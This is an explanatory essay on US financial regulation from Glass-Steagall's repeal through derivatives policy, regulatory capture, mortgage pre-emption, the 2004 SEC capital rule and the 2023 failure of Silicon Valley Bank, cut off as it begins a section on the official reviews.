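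### The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act

On November 4, 1999, the Senate passed the final version of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act by 90 votes to 8 and the House by 362 to 57. Clinton signed it on November 12. The act repealed sections 20 and 32 of Glass-Steagall and created the financial holding company, which could own banks, securities firms and insurers. To qualify, a company's banks had to be well capitalized, well managed and at least satisfactory in their lending to local communities. In March 2000 the Federal Reserve published a first list of 117 such companies.

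The act kept section 16, so a bank still could not underwrite or deal in most securities itself. It also kept limits on transactions between a bank and its affiliates, to make it harder for the rest of the group to pass losses or bad assets to the insured bank.

Congress let banks join larger and more complicated groups and made the Federal Reserve the groups' "umbrella" supervisor, but it limited the Fed's power over some of their parts. The Fed had to rely as far as possible on the Securities and Exchange Commission's work on securities affiliates. It could examine an affiliate itself only with "reasonable cause" and could not set the affiliate's capital requirement.

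Greenspan supported repeal because he wanted American banks to compete better with large foreign ones, many of which could already combine commercial and investment banking (Canada had removed a similar barrier in the 1980s). Technology and new products had also blurred the line between them. A bank that made loans, packaged them as securities and sold them was doing something close to underwriting. Supporters also expected lower prices for customers and steadier profits from diversification, though diversification helps least when the businesses lose money together, as banks' mortgage loans and mortgage securities did in 2008.

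Others argued that the old danger had passed. In 1987 Thomas Theobald, Citicorp's vice chairman, said that three outside checks on misconduct had appeared since 1933: an effective Securities and Exchange Commission, knowledgeable investors and "very sophisticated" rating agencies. The rating agencies proved a weak check, giving top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. During the 1999 debate Senator Bob Kerrey of Nebraska called fears of another 1929 greatly exaggerated.

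Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota voted against the bill and predicted that in ten years Congress would regret forgetting the lessons of the past. The Nation's *Breaking Glass-Steagall* warned that mergers would lead to "future taxpayer bailouts of too-big-to-fail financial corporations" and that supervision would be split among half a dozen federal agencies and 50 state insurance departments.

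Dorgan's explanation is plausible for 1999, when banks were profitable and few were failing. It is less convincing for the late 1980s, when the Federal Reserve first reinterpreted section 20 during a wave of bank failures. The Congressional Research Service says banks' troubles and the declining importance of deposits contributed to the calls for change. Supporters could argue in the 1980s that banks were weak and needed new business, and in the 1990s that they were strong enough to handle it.

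### Whether repeal contributed to 2008

How much repeal mattered depends partly on what one compares it with. If Congress had rejected the 1999 act, banks would still have had dozens of securities affiliates, which could underwrite mortgage securities up to the 25 percent limit. Only a return to a much stricter reading of section 20 would have kept them out of that business, so evidence that banks' securities work did harm is usually a stronger argument against the earlier loosening of the rules than against the 1999 vote.

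Much of the crisis could have happened even under the original act. Commercial banks lost heavily on home mortgages, which the act had always let them make and hold. The four sections also allowed mortgage companies that took no deposits to lend to home buyers and sell the loans to investment banks, and allowed those banks to package the loans as securities for pension funds and other investors.

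Neither Bear Stearns nor Lehman Brothers, both investment banks, had merged with a large commercial bank. Mahon, in *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999 (Gramm-Leach-Bliley)*, notes that most of the big Wall Street investment banks chose not to become financial holding companies before the crisis, perhaps to avoid the tougher supervision. The act also did not address their dependence on short-term borrowing. When one money market fund lost money on a securities firm's debt in 2008, investors pulled out of other funds in what amounted to a run.

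Repeal made some rescues easier. JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley converted into bank holding companies. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later argued that Glass-Steagall would have blocked the purchase of Bear Stearns. This is a strong argument that repeal helped contain the panic once it began. Repeal may still have made the panic more likely, and the mergers left some very large banks even larger.

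The most direct evidence against repeal comes from a European Central Bank study discussed by the Congressional Research Service. It found that securities issued by universal banks, which combine commercial and investment banking, had "a significantly higher default rate" than those issued by independent securities firms. The researchers found no evidence of the self-dealing that Pecora had described, and thought the banks had underestimated the risk of default while trying to win business from established firms. The study suggests that banks' entry made some securities worse, but it can't show how much smaller the housing boom would have been without the banks, since other firms could have competed for the same business.

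The legal scholar Arthur Wilmarth emphasizes that large financial conglomerates financed much of the mortgage boom, both by funding other lenders and by packaging loans into securities. But the 1933 act allowed banks to lend to mortgage companies as ordinary commercial lending, so only some of this activity depended on the end of Glass-Steagall.

Citigroup is the best example for critics who blame the size of banks. It lost heavily on mortgage securities, and the government put $45 billion of capital into it in 2008, much as The Nation had warned. But by then it had disposed of most of the Travelers insurance business, the part that had most needed the new law. Mahon also points out that financial firms had been consolidating well before 1999, so it is hard to say how much of their later growth came from repeal.

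Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, argued in 2013 that repeal let the win-or-lose culture of securities trading replace the more cautious culture of commercial banking. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has made a similar case. This change in culture could explain why banks took more risk even in businesses that had always been legal, an effect that can't be seen from the text of the four sections alone. But this claim is the hardest to test, because competition and executives' pay could have had the same effect. Bear Stearns and Lehman also took enormous risks without merging with a commercial bank.

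The Congressional Research Service concludes that the erosion and repeal of the limits on affiliates were probably not the main cause of the growth in private mortgage securities or of the rise and fall in house prices. The evidence supports that conclusion, though repeal may still have made some banks larger and some lending worse. Fortune (2015) likewise treats repeal as the end of decades of deregulation rather than the single event that caused the crisis.

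After the crisis, Congress included the Volcker Rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rather than restoring sections 20 and 32. The rule generally bars banks from trading securities for their own profit. It is stricter than Glass-Steagall in one respect, because it covers a bank's affiliates as well as the bank. It still allows trading on behalf of customers, so regulators had to define how the two kinds of trading differ, and the final rule ran to 541 pages, according to the Cato Institute.

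## Lobbying, capture and the rules not written before 2008

Officials loosened Glass-Steagall, but much of the damage in 2008 came from business that no strict rule covered, because officials had chosen not to write one or not to use powers they already had. The most disputed of these choices concerned derivatives, home mortgages and the capital of investment banks. The industry got most of what it wanted on all three, and many critics have concluded that it had captured its regulators.

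### How firms steer their regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when money, careers, information or a shared outlook leads a regulator to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler introduced the theory in a 1971 paper. ProMarket quotes his claim that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The 1930s limits on competition among banks fit this description well, but by the 1990s large financial firms mostly wanted fewer rules.

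Money can influence an agency without bribery. Some agencies depend on fees from the firms they supervise. Firms also donate to legislators, who can then put pressure on the agency, as five senators did for Keating. An official who hopes for a better-paid job in the industry has a reason not to antagonize it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, counts 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Agencies also depend on the industry for information. They must consider every comment they receive, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how interest groups exploit this by flooding them with complex material.

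Kwak, a law professor, focuses mainly on shared outlook, which he calls cultural capture. He argues that officials are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. Some of his evidence comes from experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random.

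None of these experiments involved bank regulators, but Kwak tells an anecdote about them. In 2010, staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, and an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's regular supervisor.

Capture is hard to prove. Under the strict definition Kwak uses, the industry must deliberately and repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest, and people can honestly disagree about where that interest lies. A bad result also doesn't prove that a decision was bad. Kwak concedes in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that regulatory decisions always have several possible explanations and that data on social influence are hard to find.

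### Why calm years favour lobbyists

Suppose a change in the rules would earn five large banks $200 million a year each and raise the chance of a crisis by a tenth of a percentage point a year. If a crisis costs the country $2 trillion, the change costs $2 billion a year on average, twice the banks' combined gain. Spread over 130 million households, that is about $15 each a year. No household will hire a lobbyist, or even read the proposed rule, to save $15, but each bank can sensibly spend millions lobbying for the change.

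The banks have this advantage in any year, but calm increases it. They collect their $200 million whatever the public believes about crises. The households' $15 is an estimate that depends on the added risk, so it falls to $1.50 if people come to think that risk is a tenth as large. A politician who blocks the change will annoy five potential donors for no visible benefit. After a crash, voters are angry and paying attention, so the banks' advantage shrinks for a while.

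Robert Rubin, Treasury secretary from 1995 to 1999, later gave a similar explanation for Washington's failure to regulate derivatives. He said that the industry opposed tighter requirements and "there was no potential for mobilizing public opinion". Crooked Timber's *Brooksley Born and Alan Greenspan* (2008), which quotes the remark, doubts this explanation because Rubin had himself asked Congress to restrain the regulator who was considering such rules.

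### Derivatives and Brooksley Born

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. For example, a company with a floating-rate loan might agree to pay a bank 6 percent a year on $100 million and receive the market rate on the same amount. If the market rate is 5 percent, the company pays the bank the $1 million difference. If it rises to 8 percent, the bank pays the company $2 million. This contract is an interest rate swap, and the $100 million, which never changes hands, is its notional value. Notional values are far larger than the money at risk. In 1997 the GAO suggested that the market value of such contracts was about 3 percent of their notional value.

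The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are derivatives that trade on exchanges. Swaps are over-the-counter contracts, which the parties arrange privately. In 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps from most of its rules if both parties were large or expert enough to qualify, the contracts were not standardized, and the parties did not trade them through a central facility.

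By 1998 the market was outgrowing those conditions. In May Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, issued a concept release, a request for comments before an agency proposes any rule. In the release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the CFTC observed that some swaps were becoming standardized, that less sophisticated users had entered the market and that firms were planning central trading systems. It also cited the GAO's count of 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives. It asked whether dealers should register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades. The agency said it was equally open to evidence for looser rules, and promised that any added restrictions would apply only to new contracts.

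On the day Born published the release, Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), announced that they had "grave concerns" about it. On June 5 they asked Congress to temporarily stop the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps. In July Rubin's deputy, Summers, explained why in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, arguing that Born had put existing contracts in doubt merely by asking the questions in her release.

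Summers argued that by considering rules for swaps, Born implied that they might legally be futures. Futures had to trade on exchanges, and the CFTC had no power to exempt futures on certain securities from that requirement. If a swap on one of those securities counted as a future, it was illegal, and a court might refuse to enforce it. He reported that dealers were already withdrawing some products and that a software company had decided to do its derivatives business in Britain, though he admitted this evidence was anecdotal.

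The legal problem was real, but Congress could have declared existing swaps enforceable and still let an agency collect reports or require capital. Summers also argued against such regulation, saying the parties were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves from fraud and from one another's insolvency. He had seen no clear evidence that new rules were necessary, and thought that those who wanted them "must bear the burden of demonstrating that need". Supporters of regulation could hardly do so in a young market that had not yet had a major disaster.

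A near disaster followed within two months. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund in Connecticut, had begun 1998 with assets about 25 times its capital and also held derivatives with a notional value of over $1 trillion. It lost most of its capital after Russia defaulted in August. On September 23 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together banks and securities firms, 14 of which put $3.6 billion into the fund so that it would not have to sell everything at once. Many of these firms, some of the most sophisticated in the world, had not known how much LTCM owed to everyone else.

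The rescue weakened Summers's argument but didn't help Born. On September 30 the chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets to study the issue. The group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. In October Congress barred new CFTC rules on swaps for about six months. Born left office in 1999.

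Her successor, William Rainer, signed the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) with the other three members. They unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law the CFTC enforced. They wanted federal or equivalent foreign supervision of any clearing system (a central body that stands between buyers and sellers and covers defaults), and accepted that other regulation might become necessary later. The agreement may have been less complete than it looked. About two weeks before the group sent its report to Congress, a White House economist wrote in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* (Williams, 1999) that nearly all the disagreements between agencies had been "resolved or smoothed over".

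Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* describes it as generally following the Working Group's approach. According to Barr, the act exempted over-the-counter derivatives from virtually all oversight by the CFTC and the SEC.

The Bank for International Settlements has surveyed the world market since 1998.

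| Date | Notional value | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | $72 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| December 1998 | $80 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| December 2000 | $95 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| June 2008 | $673 trillion | $20 trillion |

Notional value grew by about 12 percent a year between June 1998 and the act, and by about 30 percent a year afterward. The act may have encouraged the later growth by removing the legal doubts. But the market could evidently grow fast without it. An industry survey that the CFTC cited, which covered fewer kinds of contract, implies growth of about 45 percent a year between the end of 1994 and mid-1997.

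The types of contract changed too. In 1998 interest rate and currency contracts made up 98 percent of the market, but credit default swaps did the most damage of any derivative in 2008. The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and pays the buyer if a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG had sold this protection on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities without setting aside enough to pay. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to keep it from failing.

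Born had asked in 1998 about capital and reporting, which might have limited or revealed AIG's exposure. Even so, her agency might not have written good rules on both and applied them to a product that barely existed at the time. She later served on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. According to Born (2013), the commission documented how decades of deregulation and failure to regulate new markets had left the system extremely fragile. Four of the ten commissioners dissented from its report.

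### Mortgage rules that officials did not use

The Federal Reserve could have restricted bad mortgage lending without a new law. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 let it ban unfair or deceptive mortgage practices by any lender, including companies that took no deposits and had no federal supervisor. The Fed made only limited use of this power until July 2008, when it adopted broad rules for subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). It also chose not to check whether non-bank lenders owned by banking groups complied with consumer protection law. Kwak thinks this contradicted the intent of the 1994 act, which defined its coverage by the type of mortgage, not the type of lender.

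Many states passed their own laws against predatory lending, but federal regulators exempted the banks they supervised. This practice, called pre-emption, had begun with less dangerous matters, such as late fees. In 1992 Barbara Smiley sued Citibank for charging late fees that she said California law prohibited. During the case, the Comptroller of the Currency proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest. A national bank only had to follow the interest rules of its home state, and Citibank had put its credit card business in South Dakota, whose rules were generous to lenders. The Supreme Court deferred to the Comptroller and ruled for Citibank.

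In 2003 the Comptroller proposed to free national banks from many more state laws, including most limits on mortgage terms. The proposal drew more than 2,700 comments. Excluding form letters, a large majority opposed it, as did most comments from every group except one category of banking interests. The Comptroller made some changes but kept the central provision, and the rules took effect in 2004.

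There was a reasonable argument for pre-emption, since a bank that can offer the same loan in 50 states has lower costs and may charge less. But a 2017 study by Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared places where national banks had larger or smaller shares of the market, in states with and without predatory lending laws. Lending and house prices rose faster where pre-emption had the most effect, and then fell further. This is some of the best evidence that a decision of the period made the boom and bust worse.

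Lenders could also choose their regulator by changing their charter, much as California's thrifts had done in the early 1980s. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which replaced the Bank Board in 1989, depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it lost income whenever a large one left. Kwak calls it "perhaps the worst offender" among federal agencies because it seemed to attract lenders by promising lax regulation.

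Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007. By then it had already made most of the loans that ruined it, although the move is often cited as a cause of its lax lending. The move is better evidence of the pressure on regulators generally, since any agency that was strict with a large lender risked losing it to another regulator.

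The record at Washington Mutual is more damaging to the OTS. The Senate investigation *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that OTS examiners repeatedly identified serious problems with the bank's lending between 2004 and 2008. Each time the bank promised to fix them and didn't, and the OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. The agency also obstructed FDIC examiners who wanted to conduct their own review of the bank. Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of the OTS's revenue. It failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The OTS also let another lender, IndyMac, backdate new capital so that it would look stronger and avoid FDIC restrictions.

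However, charter-shopping can't explain all the bad lending. Many of the most aggressive subprime lenders were independent companies that only the states supervised, and the main federal means of restraining them was the power the Federal Reserve had left unused.

### The 2004 rule on investment banks

In April 2004 the SEC changed how the largest investment banks calculated their capital. The change did loosen the rules in some respects, but the common criticism that it allowed these firms to borrow more than 30 times their capital is mostly wrong.

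The SEC's net capital rule was meant to ensure that a brokerage firm could pay its customers if it had to close. The firm began with its capital, subtracted a percentage of the value of its securities (a "haircut") in case they fell in price, and had to have a minimum amount left. Suppose a broker has $5 billion of capital and $50 billion of securities. With an average haircut of 6 percent, it deducts $3 billion and has $2 billion left.

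Under the 2004 rule, large firms could calculate the haircut with their own risk models. If the firm in the example calculated a haircut of 3 percent, it could hold $100 billion of securities, deduct the same $3 billion and still have $2 billion left. Its leverage would rise from 10 to 20. Such models are also procyclical, like the limits banks set for their own traders.

In return, the parent companies agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. They needed a group supervisor because the European Union would otherwise have imposed its own requirements on their European business. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns all joined the program.

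In 2008 Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argued that the old rule had limited a broker's debt to 12 times its capital and that the big firms could not have borrowed so much under the old haircuts. Others simplified the claim to say that the SEC had abolished a 12-to-1 limit and leverage then soared. Leverage did rise after 2004, and Bear Stearns reached about 33 to 1 by the end of 2007.

But the large firms had not been subject to such a limit before 2004. For years they had used an alternative test that based their minimum capital on how much their customers owed them. The net capital rule applied to the brokerage subsidiaries, whereas the figures of 30 to 1 and above are for the parent groups, whose leverage the SEC had never capped. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division responsible for the rule, said in 2009 that capital in the brokerage subsidiaries had stayed stable or increased after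 the change.

The timing also counts against the popular version. The GAO looked at four of the five groups and found that three had leverage of 28 to 1 or more at the end of their 1998 financial year, each more than at the end of 2006. They had borrowed that much under the old rule, so its repeal can hardly have been essential to their borrowing in 2006.

The new haircuts may have allowed more borrowing at the margin, but nobody knows how much the firms would have borrowed without them. In exchange, the SEC gained new supervisory powers, which Kwak says "went essentially unused". Officials could see how heavily the firms relied on short-term loans but did not make them change before Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

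### What the lobbying studies found

The case histories show what the industry wanted and what officials did, and several economists have tried to measure the connection. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) matched federal lobbying reports with mortgage lending records from 1999 to 2007, covering almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. About 250 of the firms that lobbied included a mortgage lender, and these firms spent roughly half a billion dollars between 1999 and 2006 on lobbying about mortgage lending and securitization.

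The lenders that lobbied made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. The average loan in the whole sample was 1.97 times the borrower's annual income, and the ratio was about 0.15 higher for lobbying lenders, after controlling for the lender's size, its customers' incomes and local conditions. A household earning $60,000 would borrow about $127,000 at the higher ratio, compared with $118,000 at the average. The other results compare the same lender over time. A one standard deviation increase in lobbying spending was associated with an 11 percent increase in the share of loans the lender securitized and 3 percentage points more growth in its lending.

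Igan and colleagues found that lenders that lobbied on unrelated financial issues, such as money laundering, did not share the pattern of making larger loans relative to income. This is evidence against the explanation that lenders that lobby are just aggressive firms in general. When a state passed a law against predatory lending, loan-to-income ratios fell more at the lenders that lobbied most, which suggests that these lenders had been making more of the loans the law restricted.

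Areas where lobbying lenders had grown fastest from 2000 to 2006 also had more late payments in 2008. These lenders' shares did unusually badly when Bear Stearns and Lehman collapsed, and unusually well when the government announced its bank rescue. Sixteen of the 20 lenders that spent the most on lobbying received money from the rescue, although large banks were more likely both to lobby and to need help.

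The study does not show that lobbying caused the bad loans. Risky lenders had more to gain from loose rules, so they may have lobbied because they were risky. The researchers acknowledge this and can't say whether the lenders were exploiting the public or were sincerely too optimistic. They also report that 93 percent of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but most bills of any kind fail in Congress.

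Two of the same economists, Deniz Igan and Prachi Mishra, found in a 2014 paper on votes in Congress that legislators were more likely to switch to favouring deregulation when the financial industry spent more on lobbying about a bill. The association was stronger when the lobbyists had worked for the legislator. Connections may therefore matter as well as money, though lobbyists also tend to focus on legislators they think they can persuade.

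In a 2010 paper, Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that representatives who had received more campaign contributions from the financial industry were more likely to support the bank rescue in 2008. Those whose districts had more mortgage defaults were more likely to support help for homeowners that year. In later work on the boom, they found that the mortgage industry increasingly gave money to representatives of districts with many subprime borrowers. Both the contributions and the share of subprime borrowers increasingly predicted votes on housing bills. Legislators may therefore have been trying to please constituents who wanted loans as well as lenders.

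Studies of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, give mixed results. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tracked the careers of banking regulators and found that more of them left for the industry when enforcement was strict. Banks may hire them for their knowledge of complicated rules, in which case ambitious officials benefit from strictness. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues while at the SEC, though this was not true of those based in Washington.

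Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found stronger signs of capture in a working paper from the early 2020s. American officials whose salary passes a certain level face limits on lobbying their former agency. Unusually many salaries stopped just below that level, mostly at agencies with broad powers over well-paying industries. Officials apparently gave up pay to protect their future job options. The agencies where this was common issued fewer rules, and those rules cost less to comply with.

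### Britain's light touch

British politicians raise far less campaign money than American ones, but Britain also supervised its banks lightly before 2007. In 2005 Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that businesses saw the Financial Services Authority as an obstacle to efficient firms that had never defrauded anyone. That year his finance minister, Gordon Brown, promised businesses "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Summers had feared that derivatives business would move to London, and British ministers were keen to attract it.

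By mid-2007, Northern Rock, a fast-growing mortgage lender, was getting only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers and most of the rest from financial markets. In June 2007 the FSA let it use its own models to calculate its capital requirement, and the next month the bank raised its interim dividend by 30 percent. In August the markets stopped lending to it. In September savers queued outside its branches in the first run on a British bank since the 19th century. The FSA later admitted that it had supervised the bank badly.

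According to Kwak, Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, used the phrase "cognitive capture". He meant that supervisors tended to work with a bank on its problems instead of enforcing the rules against it. Britain's experience suggests that regulation could be lax without campaign donations, though London's banks had other ways to influence ministers.

### Honest mistake or capture

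Many of the officials may simply have been wrong. Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* says that the economy was doing well in 1998 and that people saw the growth of derivatives as a sign of American innovation. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders had not protected their own shareholders. *Forgotten Lessons of Deregulation*, Lincoln's paper for the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists Greenspan and Bill Clinton among the policymakers who later said they had been wrong about derivatives. Many bankers made the same mistake with their own money, including the securitization employees who bought second homes near the peak of the boom.

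Sincerity rules out bribery but not cultural capture, in which officials believe what the industry has taught them. A more useful test is what officials knew and whether they would have acted differently without the industry's influence. The OTS has the weakest defence by that test. Its examiners had recorded Washington Mutual's problems, so the agency can't claim ignorance, and its dependence on the bank's fees gave it an obvious reason to delay action.

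The evidence on derivatives is more divided. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes notes from a meeting of the regulators about Born's plans. According to the notes, Rubin said he did not disagree with the substance of what the CFTC was doing but thought there was a "better way to proceed", and Summers worried that regulators and the industry saw the CFTC's position as disastrous for markets. If the notes are accurate, Rubin's opposition was partly tactical, and the industry's alarm counted as an argument at the meeting. But Greenspan did not need lobbyists to persuade him, because he had doubted the value of much financial regulation for decades.

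One part of the 2000 act is hard to explain as an error the experts shared. The Working Group had advised Congress not to exempt contracts on physical commodities with limited supplies, which traders can manipulate more easily. Congress exempted much of the trading in energy and metals anyway, after Enron, a large energy trading company, lobbied for it. The exemption had little to do with the 2008 crisis.

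Comparing how two regulators rate the same bank helps separate the explanations for lenient supervision. In a 2014 paper, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied American banks that federal and state officials examine in turn. Federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. A mistaken belief shared by all regulators can't explain that gap, because both groups examined the same banks under the same rules. The researchers found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained it either. State officials seemed to be more lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy, and partly because they had fewer resources.

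## The 2018 easing and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

After 2008, Congress limited how lenient regulators could be with large banks. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to apply "enhanced prudential standards" to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion of assets. These covered capital, liquidity, stress tests and plans for winding the company up if it failed. In May 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still choose to apply the standards to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

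### What the 2018 Act and the tailoring rule changed

The Federal Reserve used that discretion in October 2019 to adopt a rule that sorted large banks into four categories by size and risk, a practice known as tailoring. Category IV, which had the lightest requirements, covered most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

The largest change for these banks concerned the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Before 2019, the full requirement applied to companies with $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure. Other companies above $50 billion faced a version about 70 percent as strict, according to bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*. The new rule exempted Category IV banks unless they relied heavily on short-term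 wholesale funding.

The Federal Reserve later compared the rules that Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) faced in March 2023 with those it would have faced under the old system.

| Requirement | Old rules | Rules in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full | None |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Bank's own capital stress test | Twice a year | None |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year from 2020 | Every two years, starting in 2024 |
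| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale | Reduce capital | Bank may leave them out |

Long transition periods weakened the new rules further. SVB passed $100 billion in average assets in June 2021, but its first Federal Reserve stress test would have come almost three years later.

### The argument for easing

The 2018 Act had support from both parties. The Senate passed it by 67 votes to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus in favour, and the House by 258 to 159. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Crapo of Idaho, and his allies argued that regional and community banks had not caused the 2008 crisis but were burdened by rules designed for Wall Street, and that banks had become much stronger since then. In 2015 Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, had asked Congress to raise the threshold to $250 billion. His bank then had about $40 billion of assets, and he described its business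 as low-risk. Even Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Dodd-Frank Act is named after, thought $50 billion was too low, though by then he sat on the board of Signature Bank, a midsize lender in New York.

Bank failures had fallen from 157 in 2010 to eight in 2017, and capital had risen, but both had happened under the rules that Congress was about to loosen. Supporters also argued that a $60 billion bank needs less regulation than a $2 trillion one. This was a better argument because it didn't depend on how calm the previous decade had been.

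Opponents, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren, warned that the act would make another crisis more likely. The Congressional Budget Office also expected it to increase the chance that a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets would fail. When the Federal Reserve adopted the tailoring rule the next year, Governor Lael Brainard dissented because she thought it weakened core safeguards and went beyond what the act required.

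### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB opened in 1983 and specialized in technology and life sciences companies, many of them start-ups. When venture capital funds invested in these companies, much of the money ended up on deposit at SVB. SVB's assets grew 271 percent between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29 percent for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

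The bank put much of this money into mortgage securities issued by the government or its agencies. Defaults by borrowers posed little danger, but most of the securities had at least ten years to run. Securities made up 55 percent of SVB's assets at the end of 2022, more than double the average for similar banks. Of its deposits, 94 percent were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at its peers.

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4 percent by December. The increase lowered the market value of SVB's securities, as rising rates had done to the thrifts' mortgages 40 years earlier. It also contributed to a slump in venture capital, so SVB's customers received less new money and began spending their deposits.

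The bank's managers made matters worse. SVB had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to one breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which did not reduce the actual risk. It also removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and the share price and did not take risk into account.

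On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took this as a sign of distress. The next day they withdrew more than $40 billion, and overnight the bank told supervisors it expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. Together, the two amounts were about 85 percent of its deposits. By comparison, depositors withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days in 2008.

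SVB could not raise enough cash. The Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral through its discount window, but SVB had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow there and lacked the right arrangements. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's later review says that better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but might have made its failure more orderly. California's regulator closed SVB on the morning of March 10. Signature Bank failed two days later, and the federal government guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including uninsured ones. That decision is hard to reconcile with the argument that banks of this size could not threaten the rest of the system.

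### How losses could exceed capital

Accounting rules divide a bank's bonds into two main groups. If the bank might sell a bond, it classifies the bond as available for sale and reports its market value. If it intends to keep the bond until the borrower repays, it can classify the bond as held to maturity and report roughly what it paid.

SVB's held-to-maturity securities made up 43 percent of its $212 billion of assets, or about $91 billion. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so a rise of 1 percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by about 6.2 percent, or $5.6 billion. A rise of 2.7 points would produce a loss of around $15 billion, close to the loss the bank disclosed.

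| SVB's holding company at the end of 2022 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Regulatory capital as reported | 13.7 |
| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale, after tax | −1.9 |
| Capital after those losses | 11.8 |
| Unrealized losses on securities held to maturity, before tax | −15 |
| Capital after all these losses | −3.2 |

MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) makes the same comparison, with losses of more than $15 billion and tangible common equity of $11.8 billion. Whether the losses exceeded the bank's capital depends partly on tax. If SVB could have deducted the held-to-maturity losses at the same rate as its other losses, they would have cost it about $11 billion and left $0.7 billion of capital. But a deduction is worth little to a bank with no future profits to offset.

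SVB did not have to lose any of this money if depositors stayed, because the securities would eventually pay in full, but it would still have faced the same squeeze on its income as the thrifts in 1981. Once it needed to sell, it had few good options. Selling part of the held-to-maturity portfolio would generally have forced it to report the whole portfolio at market value.

SVB published the losses every quarter, but 23 of the 24 analysts who covered the bank still rated its shares "buy" or "hold" on March 1, 2023. Short sellers, by contrast, had increased their bets against the bank since April 2022.

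### The two official accounts

Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked for a review three days after the failure. Federal Reserve staff who had not directly supervised SVB finished it on April 28, 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and that longer work might lead to different conclusions. In his cover letter to the review (Federal Reserve, 2023), Barr called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" but also blamed supervisors and weak regulation.

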